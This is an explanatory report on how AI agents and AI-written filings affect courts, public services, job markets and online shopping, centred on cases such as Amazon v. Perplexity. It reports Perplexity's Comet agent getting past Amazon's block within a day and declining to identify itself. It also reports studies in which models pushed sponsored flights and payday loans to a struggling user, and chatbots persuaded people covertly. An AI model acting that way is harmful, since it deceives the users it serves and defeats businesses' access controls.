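DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which produced legal documents and gave advice. In September 2024 the FTC charged it with deceiving customers. According to the complaint, the company had not tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its output. The FTC (2025) voted 5–0 to approve a final order that requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

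DoNotPay settled the FTC's claims without admitting liability. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned a few hundred of the company's millions of customers and services it had dropped long ago, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company also settled a separate lawsuit in which a customer said he could not use some of his documents because they were badly or inaccurately drafted.

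The FTC's order against DoNotPay covers advertising and sets no standard for the documents themselves. One member of the public asked the agency to require warnings about inaccurate legal advice and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was meant to stop the company from overstating its abilities again. DoNotPay can therefore keep selling legal documents of uncertain quality, as long as it does not exaggerate how good they are.

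## What happens when everyone can file

AI can write a job application, a planning objection or a lawsuit as easily as an insurance appeal, but each one still needs a reader. Economists call it congestion when people send more than the readers can handle and everybody waits longer, including those with the best cases.

### Effort as a filter

Writing a good letter used to take time, and that helped whoever received it. Fewer letters arrived, because people with a weak case or little interest rarely bothered to write. The effort also made a letter informative, as what economists call a costly signal, since an applicant who had studied a job and written about it had shown some interest in getting it.

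AI removes most of the cost of filing. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that appealing a council tax band, which determines a British household's local tax, would now take one click and cost about 12p. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) describes how the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, when it received five times its usual number of stories. A court or a benefits office can't close when it receives too many filings.

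Suppose an office has a fixed staff of ten reviewers who each read 20 letters a day, so it can handle 200, and it normally receives 180. AI could bring in a third more letters, make each one take 25% longer to read, or both. The backlog would grow by 40 letters a day in the first case, 20 in the second, and 80 if both happened.

| Change | Letters received per day | Letters the staff can read | Backlog after 100 working days | Wait for a new letter |
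|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 200 | none | none |
| More letters | 240 | 200 | 4,000 | 20 days |
| Longer letters | 180 | 160 | 2,000 | 12.5 days |
| Both | 240 | 160 | 8,000 | 50 days |

The office might then buy software to decide which letters the staff will read. Suppose 60 of the 240 daily letters are justified, and the software passes 90% of those and 10% of the unjustified ones. The staff now get 72 letters a day and can clear the backlog in about 18 weeks. But the software also rejects six justified letters a day without anyone reading them.

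Software that judged letters by how well they were written would do worse, because AI can make a weak case read as well as a strong one. If it passed 90% of the justified letters and 70% of the others, the staff would get 180 letters a day, still more than they could read. The office could make the software stricter, but then the software would reject more justified letters too.

### Job applications

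*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures the loss of such a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely proposals fit the job description, and the site's click records to measure how long workers spent on them.

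Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Workers who wrote tailored proposals had generally put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job. The effort was small, about a minute and a half on average, but it helped employers tell workers apart.

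After AI tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time to write. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and each application was less than half as likely to succeed.

Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses when the signal disappears by modeling the market with data from before ChatGPT, then removing the written proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other evidence of ability, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in it. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put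 them at a disadvantage when workers could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were slightly better off overall.

The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, so it may overstate the effect. It also leaves out AI's other effects on the market, including any extra applications.

Employers who can't read every application may rely more on screening software like the system in the Workday lawsuit. They could also have an AI interview every applicant. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers could do better with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Interviews also take up applicants' time, so they restore some of the effort that applying used to require. That effect may not last if applicants start sending AI agents to their interviews.

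### Objections and complaints

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in requests, caused by AI, that strains a public service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 likely cases in 11 of them. They counted a case only if officials or another reputable source had attributed the change in submissions to AI, and officials had done so in 58 cases. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In Germany, some submissions to social courts ran to over 4,000 pages.

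These cases show that many officials blame AI for the increases, but not how much of the increases AI caused. Some began before ChatGPT was released. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate.

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester, England. The newsletter Longwall describes a single resident who sent more than 500 emails, all seemingly written by AI, objecting to a housing application in the Midlands. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement. The number of objections is therefore no longer a reliable measure of how many people object.

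Information requests have risen less dramatically. Peters reports that they rose by 6% in a year at Telford & Wrekin Council and by 7% at Merton. Councils also complain that requests are complex and can lead to endless correspondence, which these counts don't measure.

Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. Even if all 77 extra inquiries came from the 1,226 extra complaints, only about one in 16 of those complaints led to an inquiry. The office has since tried to reduce the number of complaints about matters it cannot investigate.

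Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reviewed a small sample of replies to its initial assessments. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) reports that up to a third appeared to be largely AI-written. The longest submissions came from paid representatives, some of whom answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Errors also add to the work. TNO's *When AI floods government services* describes a Dutch case in which a court and a municipality spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that did not exist.

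### People who sue without a lawyer

For nearly two decades, people without a lawyer were involved in about 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. By May 2026 there had been another 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cases brought by lawyers did not decline, which suggests that many of the extra plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

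Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, some by lawyers, through AI-detection software, which flagged 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such software is unreliable and that nobody had tested it on legal documents. But the study did test it on 800 complaints filed before 2023, and it flagged only one. The software may still miss AI text that someone has edited.

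Georgetown Law also proposes other causes for the rise in cases. One is that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would increase the number of defendants without lawyers, which fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. The federal government's retreat from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025 is a better explanation, because it left people to bring their own cases. Even before then, though, the share had reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

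*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions in the same court districts as a comparison. Relative to those petitions, the share of other cases with a self-represented party rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. This makes a change in the courts a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out economic or political causes that affect prisoners less than other people. All three researchers work for an AI company.

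Self-represented people have not been noticeably more successful in the new cases. Shah and Levy found that, in cases that ended within 180 days, they still won outright less than 1% of the time. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases, up from 60% before AI, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints from the same period and found that courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The AI-written ones contained more citations and more often came from first-time plaintiffs. People who rely on AI may have weaker cases to begin with, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made their complaints worse.

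### Harder settlements

British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, report similar pressure. Claims rose by 39%, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% in a year to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year for interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing. Most tribunal offices now receive about that many a month. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these applications have historically been hard to win. Judges think AI is probably also inflating compensation claims.

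Lawyers say disputes are harder to settle when AI gives people high expectations of what their claims are worth. Suppose an employer would pay up to £15,000 to end a dispute, and the worker would accept £10,000. If a chatbot then convinces the worker that the claim is worth £40,000, no amount is acceptable to both. The International Bar Association's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* describes this problem. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say that clients who use AI also second-guess their lawyers' advice more often.

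These are impressions from people whose advice competes with the chatbot's, and no one has measured how many settlements fail because of AI. The small rise in settlements among self-represented people in US federal courts suggests that AI isn't making settlement less likely. Some workers may also be right to hold out for more, if they would previously have accepted too little because they didn't know what their claim was worth.

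### More effort for the same result

Shahidi and colleagues point out that each person can have a good reason to let an agent send many applications or complaints, even if everyone is worse off when all of them do it. Suppose 100 equally good candidates each apply to one of ten jobs, so that each job gets ten applications and each candidate has a 10% chance. If one candidate applies to all ten jobs and employers choose at random, that candidate's chance of at least one offer rises to about 62%. If all the candidates do the same, employers receive 1,000 applications instead of 100, and still only ten people get a job.

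When people compete for a fixed number of places, each person who succeeds leaves one fewer for the others. But people who claim refunds get in each other's way only if they wait in the same queue or the money runs out.

In court, each side can also respond to the other's filings with more of its own. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the court record, such as motions, replies and orders, during the first 180 days of a case. By mid-2025 the average had risen by 38% in cases with a self-represented party and by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. The self-represented cases took no less time to resolve, and their outcomes had hardly changed. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides keep writing more without settling more disputes. Litigants may not be spending more, since AI makes each document cheaper to produce, but judges still have to deal with the documents. Current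 guidance forbids federal judges to use AI to draft opinions.

### How institutions limit filing

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded in 56% of their cases, often with mild measures such as guidance on using AI. In 17% they made filing harder, which is quick to do and has worked in earlier surges.

A fee is the simplest way to discourage mass filing. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. A $30 fee would cost someone filing 500 objections $15,000, but it would also stop someone with one good complaint and no money to spare. Many places forbid fees for welfare applications for this reason. Fees don't always work. The number of people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts nearly doubled despite a $405 filing fee, though courts can waive it for people who can't afford it.

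A limit on submissions per person doesn't affect most people, but it burdens those with several genuine problems and volunteers who write on behalf of others. It also doesn't prevent long submissions, such as a 160-page report, so British councils are considering word limits, which are hardest on people with complicated cases. British authorities can already refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that Parliament did not write these rules with AI in mind.

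Limits are easy to evade if a person can open another email account, so enforcing them usually requires identity checks. These burden people without documents or a suitable phone, and anyone afraid to complain under their own name. But they can also make honest claims easier, because an office that knows who is applying can fill in much of the form. Shahidi and colleagues describe a more drastic check, in which people prove they are unique humans by having their irises scanned. Japan instead blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, which can also shut out other people on the same connection.

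Requiring people to attend an appointment in person would exclude software, but also some people with disabilities and others who can't get time off work. Some councils are considering asking residents to explain their complaints aloud. That would be hardest for people who struggle to express themselves, who Harris says are among those AI helps most.

In a quarter of the cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own. This adds no work for the person filing, but it hurts anyone whose unusual argument the software misses. The tools can also save less time than they seem to. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on British pilots that used AI to analyse responses to planning consultations. Some councils needed two to three weeks to prepare the data and get usable results, and planning officers still had to check the output.

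### The case for more claims

Some people who now file were entitled to something all along. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, difficult procedures that keep claims down. Britain's welfare ministry bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps other eligible people apply, the extra spending is money the law had already promised them. Georgetown Law similarly objects to calling people without lawyers a burden on the courts, since many have no other way to get to court.

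Whether the gain is worth the cost depends on how many of the extra claims are valid. In the example with more and longer letters, the office would need five more reviewers, who would cost $1,500 a day at $300 each. If 15 of the 60 extra letters a day are justified, the office spends $100 for each person who gets what they are owed. If only three are, it spends $500, which would be too much for a $20 refund but worthwhile for a disability pension.

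The court figures offer some support for this view. The share of self-represented cases that end in a settlement has barely changed, but the number that settle within 180 days has risen from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Nobody knows how much these people received, or how many defendants paid just to end a weak case. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is unclear whether people are getting more access to justice.

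Governments could pay benefits automatically to people they already know qualify, which would save the work of writing and reading those people's applications. Schmitz and colleagues list this as a possible reform but warn that such changes can take years, while a fee can start almost at once.

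## Whether institutions may shut out a person's agent

Besides making filing harder with fees and word limits, an institution can refuse to deal with a person's agent at all. An agent that cannot open a shop's website cannot compare its prices or ask for a refund there. The main legal test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that Perplexity was probably not breaking anti-hacking laws, but the ruling does not require Amazon to let the agent in.

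### How a site refuses an agent

The simplest way to shut out agents is to ban them in the terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. A site can also list unwelcome programs in a public file called robots.txt. Amazon has listed several of OpenAI's programs there, including one that looks up live web pages for ChatGPT users, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. The file is not legally binding, and a program can ignore it.

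Technical blocking is harder to ignore. The site's software checks for signs that a visitor is a program, then withholds the page or prevents a login. Detection is easiest if the agent identifies itself in its user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends to each site it visits. Otherwise the site relies on signs such as orders that arrive faster than a person could place them. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT's agent to buy dental chews for a puppy, but the agent could do nothing on Amazon's site.

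A site could also admit agents but show their users higher prices or fewer offers, which the users might never notice. Or it could steer customers towards its own agent, the kind Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented bowling shoes. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy things from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Amazon says those retailers can opt out. Some told The Information they thought Amazon was using bots to copy their product listings, which sometimes led it to show out-of-date details.

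### From a warning to an injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products interact with the store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. If that is right, Comet's users regained access, at least for a while. A developer can update every user's agent overnight, which is not possible with photographs that a company has already copied.

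After further warnings, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon compared Perplexity's conduct to trespassing with code instead of a lockpick. In a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of using legal threats to block innovation.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Comet's agent from the site while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and that the customers' permission did not change this.

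Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that a court had ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping bots off Amazon for now. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on the day it was due to begin, so it never took effect.

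At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as saying that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and remarked that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

### Who enters Amazon's computers

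The answer depended on how Comet works. Perplexity's servers guide the browser at every step but don't contact Amazon's servers themselves. If a user asks Comet to find dog food on Amazon, the browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon as any browser would. The agent, called the Assistant, sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers. An AI system there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as which product to open. The browser carries it out by requesting another page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

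On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as a person or a company, and considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. They read "access" as entering a computer system, and only the user's browser had entered Amazon's. They concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

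Earlier cases did not settle the question. Power Ventures, for example, had lost to Facebook under the same law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. In another case, a lower court had refused to apply the law to a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but as with the extension, its developer's servers do not access the other company's system.

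Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that a browser does not decide where to go next, and that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges did not choose between the comparisons and held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entering Amazon's servers.

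That distinction makes little difference to the shopper. If the browser ran on a computer Perplexity owned, the shopper would make the same request and receive the same dog food, but the legal answer might change. The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about the meaning of criminal laws in favour of the accused, a principle called lenity. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes the judges' concern that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution just for browsing with an AI tool.

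The judges also doubted that Amazon needed urgent protection. They found its security concerns unconvincing, and they considered its evidence that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product to be weak and abstract. They wrote that an injunction would restrict consumer choice and hold back a new technology. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

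### What the ruling leaves open

The appeal concerned only the temporary order, so the judges decided what Amazon was likely to prove on the evidence so far. The case has gone back to the lower court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization to enter customers' accounts, because it found that Perplexity had not entered them.

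An agent that runs on its developer's servers may fare worse in court. It can keep working after the user closes the laptop, but the servers contact the shop directly, as Power Ventures' systems contacted Facebook. The court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as the one gaining access. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to keep the browser on the user's machine, even where another design would be more convenient.

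Amazon can still sue for breach of contract or for a tort such as trespass. A contract claim mattered in an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the question of hacking, but the lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

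Contract law also brings the customer into the dispute. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also be breaking those terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and asks whether Amazon could sue its own customers. Amazon might not have to sue, because a customer who feared losing an account would probably give up the agent first.

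On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but the August ruling depended so heavily on how Comet communicates that a factual mistake could change the outcome.

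### Security, identification and advertising

Amazon says agents like Comet put customers' data at risk. In a warning letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. In a joint brief with Mozilla and others, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, replied that Comet stores the Amazon password only on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity. Both statements can be true, since a company's terms may allow it to collect more than its software does.

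Screenshots are a harder issue. According to the brief, Comet does not reach private information, such as past purchases, unless the user or the Assistant opens a page that displays it. But asking the agent to reorder last month's coffee would open such a page, and Perplexity could then receive information from it. The customer may well accept that in return for the help, though few would know what else was on the screen.

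Amazon also wants agents to identify themselves. A shop that cannot tell an agent from its customer will find it harder to trace a mistaken order or notice a thief using someone's account. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the Assistant. This is probably the weakest part of its position, because an honest representative normally says whom it represents. But Amazon had already said it would not admit the agent, so the Assistant would have lost access by identifying itself. Shops could more easily demand identification if they needed a good reason to refuse agents that provided it.

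The third complaint is about the quality of the shopping. Amazon's letter says that Comet did not offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way to them, which can save time and packaging. A customer who dislikes this can stop using the agent, so the complaint is a better argument for warning customers than for deciding for them whether to use it.

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's real reason for banning bots was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience". Amazon could have both motives, but it earns money from ads that people see while they shop, and an agent doesn't need to view those ads to shop for someone.

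The groups that supported Perplexity were more concerned with who controls access to the web than with shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would give companies a "veto power" over how people use public information on their sites, and would weaken competition. Its point about public information is sound, because anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without an account, but it is less relevant to purchases, which take place inside a customer's account.

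The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, worried about how the case would affect journalists and researchers. The ACLU explains in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that software is often the only way to investigate a platform at the scale it operates. The Instacart study needed hundreds of volunteers to photograph their screens by hand, and a tool that did this automatically could have revealed far more prices. If such a tool counted as hacking, researchers could face criminal penalties for using it. The Knight Institute called the ruling "a win for user control".

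Goldman sees problems with both sides' positions. If every site could make its own binding rules about software, people would have to read each site's terms before visiting, and many would break them by accident. But sites need some power to shut out hostile programs, and he expects them to claim more than they need.

### Retailers after the ruling

Amazon's next dispute was with Meta, which had just launched an agent called Muse. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse, and the August ruling did not prevent it from doing so.

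Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon blocked Muse for reasons of security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse stores these details securely and can use them without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history, though some customers might prefer this.

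An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying that such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for an app that advertises a restaurant's meals and takes orders for them, but it fits less well when a customer sends someone to collect dinner. Muse has features of both, since it is a large company's product but visits a shop because a customer asked it to.

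Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. eBay was moving to stop independent agents from completing purchases, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*. Target had planned a partnership with Google's Gemini, but Glossy's *Fashion Briefing* reports that it warned customers about purchases made through Gemini. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that some sites still accepted agents while others blocked them.

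A large shop might refuse agents that a small one would welcome. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of a shop's customers want to send an agent. The shop makes $10 on each customer's purchase, plus $3 from advertisements if the customer does the browsing.

| Customers who still come if the shop blocks agents | Profit if it blocks them | Profit if it admits them |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | $1,170 | $1,000 |
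| 77 | $1,001 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $650 | $1,000 |

Blocking agents pays as long as at least 77 of the 100 customers come anyway. A shop that people visit out of habit, or because they have already paid for a membership, can probably count on that, but a little-known shop can't, because some customers may only find it through an agent. In the table, every agent the shop admits buys something there. In practice, some would find a better price elsewhere, which gives an expensive shop another reason to keep agents out.

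Lawyers have advised retailers to prepare for both possibilities. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, recommend that retailers explicitly ban agents in their terms, improve their detection software and keep records of any agent that gets round it. They also suggest saving copies of product pages, so that a retailer can prove what its site displayed if an agent described it wrongly. These copies would be useful even to a retailer that welcomes agents.

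### Dealers and a right to be represented

A car dealer has less need for technical barriers, because a salesperson can ignore an agent's message. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska argues that dealers should not refuse to engage merely because a buyer has become better equipped to negotiate. Shefska runs CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers, so his business depends on dealers replying.

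Shefska thinks a dealer that would give a human shopper a written price should need a compelling security or operational reason to withhold that price from the shopper's agent. He would let the dealer check that the agent is genuine and authorized by its user, and he does not want a law that forces every business to negotiate with every agent.

Some dealers could meet this modest standard without helping anyone. A dealer who gives no written prices to people would not have to give them to agents either. Buyers would still have to visit the showroom, where the dealer has the advantage of experience. A duty to publish full prices would help buyers more, including those who have no agent.

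If a dealer refuses to deal with the agent, the buyer can still phone the dealer, pass on each offer and ask the agent what to say next, as people did with the adviser in *Choose Your Agent*. But if each call takes 15 minutes, getting quotes from ten dealers takes two and a half hours, and most people would stop well before the tenth. The refusal is a form of sludge because it brings back the effort the agent was supposed to save.

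Shefska expects the problem to shrink as businesses discover that agents bring them customers who are ready to buy. A dealer whose system answers agents instantly also saves its salespeople hours of preliminary questions. CarEdge is building software to give agents direct access to dealers' stock and prices. Walmart is developing a similar connection for shopping agents it has approved. Meta and the software company Sierra have announced a Personal Agent Protocol, a common way for businesses to recognize authorized agents.

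Such systems would solve the problem of identification, but they let the business decide which agents to approve. Walmart's approval could depend on security, or on whether an agent's developer agrees to favourable terms. A business that can recognise agents can also more easily quote them a different price. When Kern asked about this, Shefska said that a dealer should not treat a customer less favourably for using an agent, though he would leave dealers free to negotiate ordinary commercial terms. It would be hard to distinguish unfavourable treatment from ordinary negotiation in a business where almost every customer pays a different price.

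A law giving people the right to be represented by an agent would have to define who counts as an authorized agent and when a business may refuse one. California's privacy law already does some of this for agents that send deletion requests. A car dealer, however, has no duty to sell at any particular price, so a right to send an agent would guarantee the buyer a reply but not a good offer. Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in federal and state legislation on AI agents. Such legislation could as easily strengthen a business's power to refuse agents as limit it.

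## Whose interests the agent serves

Once a shop lets in an agent, the customer depends on that agent to choose well. The agent may choose badly, either because its provider earns money from sellers or because sellers and platforms have learned how to influence it. The customer may then get a worse deal without noticing.

### Who pays for the agent

An agent costs money to run, and the user does not necessarily pay for it. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some providers will give agents away and earn money from advertising, or bundle them with phones or delivery services. OpenAI began a pilot of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The pilot reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

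Suppose an agent can recommend a $90 toaster that earns its provider nothing, or an equally good $100 toaster that earns the provider an $8 commission. Recommending the $100 toaster costs the user $10. If the provider expects to make another $120 from this user, and the user would leave after discovering the commission, the recommendation is still profitable for the provider as long as the chance of discovery is below about 7%.

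Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* argues that no one will trust an agent that doesn't act in their best interests. Providers therefore have a reason to be loyal to users, but it is a weak one if users can't tell whether an agent serves them.

A single line in a model's instructions can be enough to make it favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated the test with twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. They told each model in its instructions that it worked for a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

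The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user asked to book with the other airline by name, the models still brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and usually did not make clear that it was sponsored. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations with a user in financial trouble. These tests measure how readily a model obeys the company that deploys it, not how often companies give such instructions.

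### Persuasion that shoppers miss

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how promotion affects people's choices. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They promoted a random fifth of the books, so a participant who ignored the promotion would choose a promoted book about 20% of the time.

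Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were promoted. The table shows the average across all participants, counting those who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
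| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion mattered far more than placement. The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still persuaded many more people than the search page did, and only 14.6% of them noticed any bias.

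The experiment gives less evidence of harm. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But the books were free and promoted at random, so nobody overpaid, whereas a traveller who takes a $1,300 flight instead of a $600 one clearly loses.

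### What the agent knows about its user

A provider can also profit from what users tell their agents. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of using personal data to set an individual's price. The group argues that agents get more data, trust and access, with even less responsibility.

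An airline's website might record that someone has looked at the same flight three times. The person's AI agent may know that they are going to a wedding on Saturday and would pay up to $600. If the airline learned this, it could charge $590 for a seat it would otherwise have sold for $400. It is unknown how often agent providers pass on such information.

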